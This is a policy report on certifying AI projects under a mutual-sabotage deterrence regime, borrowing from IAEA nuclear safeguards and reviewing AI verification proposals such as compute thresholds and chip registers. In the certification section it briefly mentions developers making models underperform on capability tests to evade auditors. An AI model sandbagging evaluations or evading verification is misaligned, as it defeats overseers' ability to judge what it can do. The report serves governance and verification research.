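# Certifying AI projects as non-threatening through safeguards-style verification

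## Why a deterrence regime would need a way to certify projects

Under a certification scheme, an inspection body would examine an AI project and certify, for a limited period, that rival states have no cause to sabotage it. Some strategists expect governments to threaten sabotage if they come to believe that a rival's AI could give it lasting dominance or escape human control. Most AI work gives no reason for sabotage, but chatbots, coding assistants and weather models run on much the same equipment as the projects that rivals might fear. A state that threatens sabotage therefore needs a way to tell which projects to leave alone. One suggestion borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

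### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable rival projects that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the proposal, argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Promises of good behavior would not help, since Russia, in the paper's example, would take no comfort from American assurances. A developer that lost control of such a system would also endanger everybody, including its allies. A project is "destabilizing"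 if it leads states that fear either outcome to threaten to disable it before it finishes.

The main parties are the United States and China, and each threatens the other. Either could begin with covert interference in its rival's work, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think all of these measures are feasible today, because the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.

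The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM is preemptive. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state acts when it perceives a rival's project as an imminent threat, before the project has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Certification matters because the regime can work only as well as states can judge what their rivals are building.

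"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the clearest case for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors with no human researchers in the loop. It also proposes that states spare data centers that only serve ordinary customers. The threat needs this exemption because, if every large data center were a target, the demand would amount to giving up advanced AI altogether, which the states making it do not intend to do themselves.

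It is unclear whether states will behave like this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a regime of threatened sabotage as something that may come about by default. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that the threat is itself coercive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. A certificate that spares a project from sabotage is useful only if someone is threatening sabotage, so the case for certification depends on MAIM, or something like it, emerging.

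### The second half of a threat

A deterrent threat must include a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In the standard illustration, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, the person under threat has no reason to stop.

A little arithmetic shows how much rests on the assurance. Let q be the chance that a state suffers sabotage if it runs a destabilizing project, and p the chance that it suffers sabotage if it holds back. Let C be the cost of sabotage, and G the gain from finishing the project unhindered. Crossing the line is then worth (1 − q)G − qC on average, and holding back is worth −pC. Holding back is the better choice when

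(q − p) × C > (1 − q) × G.

Suppose that G and C are equal and that a destabilizing project has an 80% chance of being hit (p). If a harmless project has a 10% chance (q), the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.2, so restraint is the better choice. If q rises to 70%, the left side falls to 0.1 and restraint is no longer the better choice, even though the threat is just as severe. If the threatener cannot tell harmless projects from destabilizing ones, p equals q and the left side is zero, so making the sabotage more destructive does not change the result.

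The same inequality shows the limits of better discrimination. If the prize is worth ten times the loss from sabotage, an 80% chance of being hit does not deter, even when harmless projects are perfectly safe. A certificate can change p but does little about G. *Refining MAIM*, a signed opinion essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the same objection, arguing that sabotage will probably delay a project rather than end it, and that delay is a weak deterrent to a state that thinks its survival is at stake. The inequality also leaves out the fear that the other side will get there first, which pushes states further toward racing.

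Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make someone act. Assurances are easier to give in deterrence, because each day that the opponent stays put and nobody shoots confirms them. He added that a threat meant to stop something already under way is partly compellence. Frontier AI development is already under way on both sides, so MAIM's threat is probably closer to compellence, where the threatening state has to spell out what would satisfy it.

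In cases of nuclear coercion, the credibility of the assurance was more often the obstacle than the credibility of the threat, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a study that covers South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. South African leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. In other cases, the target feared a third party that had larger demands and its own means of attack. Some targets also feared that a concession would reveal something new and invite further punishment. Saddam Hussein, for example, tried to admit only what he thought his opponents already knew.

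An AI developer might open its data centers to inspection and still be sabotaged over an unrelated trade dispute, or by a state that never agreed to the inspections. The inspections might also show potential attackers what to target.

### How a frontier model is made and used

The cases are hard to tell apart partly because of how the technology works. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Its developer finds good values for the weights in a training run. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Repeating this across trillions of tokens takes many thousands of specialized chips working in parallel, in one data center or several linked ones, with enough power and cooling to run them.

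Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a model that uses all its weights for every token takes about six FLOP per weight per token. Such a model with a hypothetical trillion weights and 50 trillion tokens of training text would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish the training in about 87 days.

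This first phase, pre-training, produces a model that continues text. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it further on worked examples and on tasks where software or human judges score its attempts. Developers also surround the finished model with tools and programs that let it carry out long jobs. MIRI stresses that these later steps can add considerable ability in ways developers do not fully foresee. A test of a model halfway through its development may therefore understate what it will eventually be able to do.

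Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes roughly two FLOP per weight per token. The same imaginary cluster could in principle produce some 20 million tokens a second, though memory limits would lower the real figure. Those tokens might be answers to customers or the work of many thousands of automated researchers designing the next model. The two uses could look much alike from outside the building because the chips and the power supply are the same. The weights are stored as a file, and a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model somewhere else.

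A developer can also produce dangerous abilities without aiming for them. According to the MIRI essay, a model that improves at programming has probably improved at AI research too. A project's purpose is therefore weak evidence of what it will produce.

### The observability objection

The best-known case that states will misjudge one another's AI progress is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, which would lead to sabotage and perhaps retaliation. They might also miss a new model design and respond too late.

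He gives four reasons to expect such errors. First, chips, computing capacity and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor proxies for progress. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts and surprised senior US policymakers. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work is spread across many laboratories and sites, and he counts at least a dozen American companies among the laboratories. Fourth, spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so monitoring itself raises tensions. A state that feels unsure has a motive to strike first, since it knows that the other side is making the same calculation. Schelling had described the same problem with nuclear weapons, where an enemy who believes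 that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what one hoped to deter.

Companies have a milder version of the problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. The document looks back on the company's pause in training its most capable models in September 2026.

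Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold in September 2025. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they deny that this counts against MAIM in particular. They argue that any race to superintelligence would produce the same fears, and that without agreed rules states would act on them in a less orderly way. They say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

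The first part of this reply seems right, but it explains where the problem comes from without solving it. The argument from ambiguity is weaker. Vagueness can strengthen a deterrent's threat, since a cautious state will stay well back from a line it cannot see. But it damages the deterrent's assurance, because the same state can never be confident that it has stayed back far enough. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives the example of the American oil embargo of 1941. Washington deliberately kept Japan guessing about its oil policy and met Japanese concessions with new demands. Tokyo chose war after concluding that the embargo did not depend on Japan's behavior.

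Hendrycks and Khoja's more substantial answer is verification. They expect deterrence to rely at first on espionage and each state's own means of sabotage, and later on inspections and other checks that both sides accept. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure access for inspectors, but states need that access to know when to carry out the threat. This is less of a problem if the owners of harmless projects volunteer for inspection. The risk of being sabotaged by mistake gives them a strong reason to do so, provided that inspection does make them safer. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. States could monitor these activities more easily, but they would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

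### What a certificate would be

Certification is one way states might keep those benefits. Here, a certificate is a time-limited finding by an inspectorate that a named AI project meets agreed conditions and should not be a target of deterrent action. The inspectorate could be an international body or one that two rivals run jointly. The inspected party is the state or company that owns the project. The finding has to expire because the project will change. Its owner can retrain the model, add tools to it or move it.

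Proposals of this kind rely on four measures. The inspected party first declares its data centers and other sites, the chips in them and the work they do, which gives inspectors specific claims to check. Compute accounting then compares what the chips could have done with what the owner says they did. If the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster described above declared three months of customer service but could show only a third of the expected output, inspectors would ask how the remaining capacity had been used. Evaluations test what the models can do, since the case of DeepSeek-R1 suggested that the amount of computing is an uncertain guide to ability. Access to buildings, records and equipment lets inspectors verify the other three measures instead of relying on trust.

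In the earlier inequality, a certificate is meant to lower p, the chance that a restrained state suffers sabotage anyway. It can do that only if the states making threats have agreed in advance to honor it. It must also be hard to obtain by cheating, because a destabilizing project with a certificate would get the protection intended for harmless ones. That would lower q too, and could leave the deterrent weaker than it would be without certificates.

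No such deterrence regime exists as of December 2026. Washington and Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue that September. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes it as a channel for warnings about serious incidents and for comparing testing practices. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect it to take up comprehensive AI governance.

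## How nuclear safeguards reach a conclusion

The closest existing model for an AI certificate is the finding the IAEA makes each year about almost every state with a safeguards agreement. The state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras, and analysts compare the results with whatever else they know about the state. The IAEA defines each step in its *Safeguards Glossary*, last revised in 2022. It concedes there that it cannot give absolute assurance and says it aims for credible assurance instead.

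The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a model text, INFCIRC/153, that the agency's Board of Governors approved in April 1971. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have looser agreements, under which the IAEA chooses which facilities to safeguard from those the states offer.

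Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the agency does not have to show that anyone was building a bomb. The one legal exception is that a state may withdraw material for military uses the treaty does not prohibit, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the agency.

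### Declarations and design information

A state's first report lists all nuclear material the agreement covers and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds an inventory from this list. The state then reports changes monthly and sends a full balance after each stocktaking. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it does not cover mines.

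To produce these reports, the state has to run its own accounting system. It divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", each a plant or part of a plant where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The IAEA matches shipments from one area against receipts in another, including one state's reported exports against another's reported imports, so a false entry has to match the records kept at the other end of the transfer. The agency does not query discrepancies below a small threshold, which is about 16 grams for plutonium.

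States also supply design information, which describes each facility's layout, equipment and operation. They must send a preliminary version as soon as they decide to build, and update it when the plant changes in ways that matter for safeguards. Inspectors use it to decide where to measure and to list the equipment the plant cannot run without. They compare the finished building with the description and return periodically to check that it is still accurate. They may do so until the agency has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned. All later steps depend on this one, because an undeclared pipe that bypassed a measuring tank would make the tank's readings worthless.

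### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" for each nuclear material, which is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This quantity allows for processing losses and differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes the state already has the necessary plants, has practiced on substitute materials and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the device. It leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

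| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
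| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Conversion times determine the timeliness goals, which limit how long a diversion may go undetected. In principle, separated plutonium needs checking every few weeks, while low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, can go months between checks. The significant quantity and the timeliness goals address different tactics. A state might remove a significant quantity at once and rush to finish a weapon before anyone noticed, or take small amounts over a year and hope that no single loss stood out.

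### The material balance

Accountancy is the measure to which the IAEA gives fundamental importance. At the end of a period, usually about a year, the operator takes stock and works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

At a typical power reactor, the result should be zero because the material sits in fuel assemblies that can be counted, and any other figure points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. At plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid, powder or gas, the result should differ from zero because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes and vessels.

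Suppose a reprocessing plant, which chemically extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a balance at this kind of plant is 1%, so one standard deviation is 80 kg. If the plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and counts 560 kg at the end, then 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is missing on paper. But a plant that had lost nothing would show a shortfall at least that large in about three years out of ten.

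Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A true loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To have a 95% chance of detection, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

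(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

This is about 33 significant quantities. A state that took one, or 8 kg, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Taking ten, or 80 kg, would raise it to about 26%. The IAEA generally sets its false alarm rate at around 1%, lower than in this example, to avoid investigating innocent plants. At that rate, the smallest loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time rises to about 318 kg.

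The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a plant with better instruments could detect smaller losses. But halving the error would still leave a detection limit of 16 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg as reliably, the plant would have to keep its material accounting error within about 0.03% of throughput.

Taking stock more often helps only in part. If the same 1% error applied to monthly balances, the limit for each month would be about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would also give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The limit for the year's total depends on the type of error. Random errors partly cancel, so if all the error were random, the limit would fall to about 76 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument can err in the same direction every month, and repeating the measurement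 does not remove that bias. If all the error were of this kind, the limit would still be 263 kg.

A state that knew these numbers could exploit them. It could remove plutonium, record the full loss as material unaccounted for and rely on the uncertainty to hide the removal. It could reduce the unaccounted-for amount by overstating how much left as waste. It could also falsify the records, so that containers were labelled as holding more than they did. Inspectors can find this last fraud only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures.

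Large plants therefore need measures that do not depend on subtracting one large total from another. A camera above a doorway or a radiation sensor on an exit route can directly show material being moved, however much the plant processes in a year.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Containment and surveillance are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, so that inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it. When a power reactor runs for 18 months between refuelings, for instance, inspectors can seal the closed core and check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Some seals contain a fiber-optic loop and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Others are single-use and have unique markings. An intact seal proves little by itself, so inspectors also examine the container and how the seal is attached.

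Other instruments run unattended. Some count bundles of spent fuel as they leave a reactor. At research reactors, sensors measure the coolant's temperature and flow, which show how much heat the reactor has produced. That total can reveal whether somebody has used the reactor to make undeclared plutonium.

When a seal is broken or the footage has a gap, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurement. This does not show that anyone has taken material, so they measure again to find out. Where measuring again would be difficult, they normally use two independent devices, so that the record stays complete if one fails.

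Inspectors do not measure every item in a store. They choose a sample large enough to have a good chance of including at least one container that somebody has tampered with. If a store has N containers, a diverter would need to empty D of them to obtain a significant quantity, and inspectors will accept a probability β of missing all of these, then the IAEA's formula for the sample size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

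Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. Emptying four would yield a significant quantity. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must check 438 containers. A 50% chance requires 160, and a 20% chance requires 55. The IAEA uses all three levels. The formula assumes that inspectors will recognize an emptied container when they measure it. That assumption is safer when all the plutonium is gone than when a little is missing from each of many containers.

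The agreements limit how often inspectors come and where they go. On routine inspections, they have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits without warning. The agreements also cap annual inspection effort. For the largest plutonium plants, the cap is 30 person-days multiplied by the square root of the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. The 8,000 kg plant could receive up to about 2,700 person-days a year, or roughly seven inspectors on site every day. Small facilities, with less than 5 kg of plutonium or its equivalent, get at most one routine inspection a year.

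Two further arrangements deal with cheating between visits. Inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once, because a state might otherwise move material from one plant to another so that it is counted twice. At some fuel factories, the operator sends its production data to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the plant with what the operator has already declared.

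If the agency thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover other places. It has to consult the state first, and extra access normally depends on the state's agreement.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

All of these measures work best on material that a state has declared. Comprehensive agreements have always covered undeclared material too, but the discovery of undeclared activities in Iraq and elsewhere in the early 1990s showed that routine inspections revealed little about such activities, and that an accurate declaration could still be incomplete. The IAEA began a reform program in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which a state can adopt alongside its safeguards agreement.

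The protocol also requires states to declare research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on nuclear sites, factories that make nuclear equipment, uranium mines and exports of specified equipment. States must submit the first declaration within 180 days, then update it annually and report exports quarterly. A hidden weapons program would need equipment, skilled people and raw material as well as a plant, so these declarations give analysts more chances to notice inconsistencies.

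The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". At nuclear sites, they can visit selected places to confirm there is no undeclared material. At most other declared locations, they need a reason, such as an inconsistency in the state's information. The protocol forbids them to check everything mechanically or systematically. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, but if inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or design check, it can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. It must put the request in writing and give its reasons. The state can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial and other sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

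Short notice is more useful when the activity leaves traces, as nuclear work does. An inspector wipes an ultraclean cloth over equipment or a wall, and a laboratory examines particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Their composition can reveal what people have handled in the building, including in the past. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that had declared only low enrichment would need an explanation. The method is so sensitive that slight contamination can give a misleading result, so inspectors work in pairs to keep samples clean and may swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter. They also take swipes during ordinary inspections, and the protocol lets them do so in more places. It also allows sampling of air, water and soil over a wide area, once the Board of Governors has approved the technique and its procedures.

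### From evidence to a conclusion

A group of analysts for each state combines the state's declarations, the results of the agency's own checks and outside information, including satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and intelligence that other governments volunteer. Most of the material comes from the first two sources. The analysts look for inconsistencies, such as a purchase that doesn't fit the declared program.

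For states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, analysts map the routes by which each state could obtain a significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. A state might, for example, divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors can then concentrate on the most important steps. Internal committees review the analysts' findings, and the Director General reports the resulting conclusions to the Board each year.

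These conclusions come in two main strengths. The "broader conclusion" is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. It requires both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency must have found no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The narrower conclusion is that declared material remained in peaceful activities, which leaves open whether the state has undeclared material. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can reduce inspections at some of the state's facilities, because diverted material would be less useful without hidden plants to process it.

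Even the broader conclusion is based on the absence of warning signs, so its value depends on how likely inspectors were to notice any that existed. It is strong evidence when analysts have years of consistent declarations and samples, but weaker when they have seen little.

The IAEA declines to draw any conclusion about some countries. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends much of the normal verification. The Director General's 2025 report explains that the original version of the protocol limits verification too much for the IAEA to keep drawing conclusions about states that still use it. By the end of 2025 there were 11 such states, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news account. Few of them are plausible bomb-makers. The agency withholds a finding because it has too little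 access to support one, even when it has no particular suspicion.

During 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 179. According to El Balad, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, 138 of them with Additional Protocols as well. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of those 138 and the narrower one for the other 63, where it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material. It also reached the narrower conclusion for 32 states without a protocol. The 2024 total for the broader conclusion was also 75, including Morocco for the first time. Nearly three decades after the protocol was adopted, fewer than two in five of the states under safeguards have the broader conclusion.

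The work behind these conclusions included almost 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, an average of about two a year for each, although large plutonium plants receive far more attention. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. El Balad quotes Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, as saying that the agency continues to draw conclusions despite turbulent international events and limited resources.

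### A finding about a state

The IAEA's annual conclusion covers a state and the nuclear material in it. It does not certify a particular reactor or research program as harmless, so a neighboring government worried about one enrichment plant would not receive a certificate for it. The agency does produce results for individual plants, but it sends them to the state concerned. One statement, usually due within 60 days of an inspection, describes what inspectors did and any discrepancies they found. A later statement gives the amount of material unaccounted for in each balance area.

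When the agency analyzes possible routes to a weapon, it considers what a state could technically do, not what the state intends. Its conclusion covers only the previous calendar year. A state can receive the broader conclusion while keeping an enrichment plant that could later produce weapons material, because enrichment for peaceful use is legal. An inspectorate that told rivals to leave a named AI project alone would have to go further, because those rivals would want to know what the project might do before the certificate expired.

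## What an AI certificate would attest to

IAEA inspectors check whether a government's nuclear material is where the government says it is. They do not have to decide whether the government is peaceful. An AI inspectorate would also need a claim it could check. "This project is non-threatening" does not qualify, because it is a forecast of what a model will be able to do and how its owner will use it, and two governments could examine the same data center and reach opposite answers.

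The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several narrower claims, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of computing behind a system. But most claims that would reassure a rival are negative claims that a project has not done something. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims as a challenge of verification. One prohibited training run is enough to disprove the claim that there were none, but confirming it requires accounting for everything the chips did.

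### Four claims inspectors could check

The simplest claim is that a project has carried out no training run above an agreed number of FLOP. To check this, inspectors need to know how many chips the project has, how fast they are and how long they were used for any one run. Small clusters could be exempt, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at combining distant clusters for a single large run. A compute threshold misses any dangerous activity that needs no large new run. For example, much of an intelligence recursion consists of running many copies of existing models as researchers, which a company that already had a very capable model could do for months without breaking the rule. The same rule would deny certification to a project training a very large model for drug discovery, because a FLOP count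 does not depend on what the model is for.

A broader certificate would attest that the chips ran only workloads that the owner declared and the inspectorate approved, including running models as well as training them. Inspectors would have to match the chips' working time to a list of approved jobs and confirm that each job was what the owner called it. They could still miss harmful work inside an approved category. If the approved job is answering customers, the developer's own research team could pose as a customer, and the chips' activity would not look unusual. Inspectors could find out by reading the conversations, but few customers would accept that. Requiring approval could also delay harmless work that is new or urgent. A scientist with an idea for a better medical model, for example, would have to wait for permission to try it.

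A certificate could attest that the project has no model more capable than an agreed limit. Of the possible claims, this comes closest to addressing what rivals fear. Inspectors would need to test every model, including unreleased ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals for domestic American regulation, suggests a single index that combines many tests, some of them private so that developers cannot prepare for them. It acknowledges that a company might make its models underperform, but says auditors could probably detect this. Tests can also miss abilities that a developer adds later with better tools. The limit would also exclude a company that used a very capable general model only to serve customers.

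One proposed variant avoids this last problem. Developers could sell their newest models but could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Inspectors would then have to decide which uses count as AI research.

Finally, a project could claim that it uses no more than an agreed share of its compute to improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers might have to devote 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Inspectors would have to sort compute by purpose, which is difficult because safety research often improves capabilities too. The proposed solution is to require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company secretly used that share to improve capabilities, its competitors could then read the research.

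Limiting the share of compute that a laboratory spends on capability research does not limit the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its baseline that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months and that, for a given model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Under these assumptions, a laboratory that cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 5% would continue that research at about a third of its former pace, rather than a tenth. After some 20 months of growth, the 5% would be as much compute as the 50% had been at the start. Developers could also move research outside the company, for example by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban them from buying such data.

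A small institute with no customers would break this rule, whatever it studied. The leading companies would also have to make large changes to comply. Gan reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts was not for paying customers, so the customers' share would have to rise from at most 27% to 70%.

Rivals would probably most like a certificate to attest to a model's capabilities, but inspectors can test a model only once it exists. They can check the other claims while work is under way, but those checks don't measure the danger itself, and they all depend on knowing what the chips did.

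### What plays the part of plutonium

Accountancy works for plutonium because plutonium is scarce, measurable and essential to a plutonium bomb, and because stealing it reduces the stock by the amount taken. The ingredients of AI share these properties to very different degrees.

| Ingredient | Scarce | Measurable | Necessary | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, with few suppliers | Yes, by counting | Yes, in large numbers for frontier models | Yes |
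| Compute | Yes, because chips are | Indirectly, from chips and time | Yes, but the amount needed changes | Yes, though its results are easy to copy |
| Weights | Only while the owner keeps them secret | One copy is easy to check; the number of copies is not | Yes, to run a model | No |
| Data | Partly, since much is public | Quantity yes, value hardly | Yes | No |
| Algorithms | Only while secret | No natural unit | Yes | No |

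Chips are the part of an AI project best suited to safeguards-style verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, like nuclear material, require heavy investment and have both civil and military uses.

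Unlike nuclear material, chips are not radioactive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that this makes them harder to detect at borders, and that much nuclear inspection relies on linking radiation to the exact composition of a material. An inspector could not learn what a server had been used to train by wiping a cloth over it.

The same work compares a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because a chip is where the processing happens, and it compares data to the material being processed. Inspectors can detect that plutonium has left a store by measuring what remains, but a chip that did prohibited work yesterday is still in its rack and looks the same. Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chips' time was used as well as count the chips. This makes compute, rather than the chip, the nearest equivalent to a quantity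 of material. Conveniently, nobody can stockpile compute, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost, although a developer can store what the chip produced in the hours it worked.

Weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a raw material. Accountancy cannot detect their theft, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls based on hardware. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip training, the expensive step that inspectors would monitor. Algorithms are even harder to track, since a researcher can remember one and take it to a new employer.

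Most proposals choose chips largely by ruling out the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends treating advanced chips like enriched uranium because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are tangible. Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of where chips are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that, with the right preparation, the main difficulties of verifying hardware would be ones that nuclear arms control has managed before. That preparation includes finding ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies this would take.

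The weakest point in the case for chips is the number needed, because better software reduces the compute that a given ability requires. By contrast, eight kilograms of plutonium will remain a significant quantity for as long as the physics of bombs stays the same.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The strictest rule worked out in detail so far comes from researchers at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The treaty is for states and includes no certificates for projects, but it gives a worked example of a compute threshold with specific numbers.

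| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The imaginary 100,000-chip cluster from the start of this report would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and its 87-day run would use about 300 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted amount. The draft allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

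For a training run in the middle band, the developer has to show inspectors all its code and training data and use only techniques from an approved list. Either country's inspectors can refuse to approve the run. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

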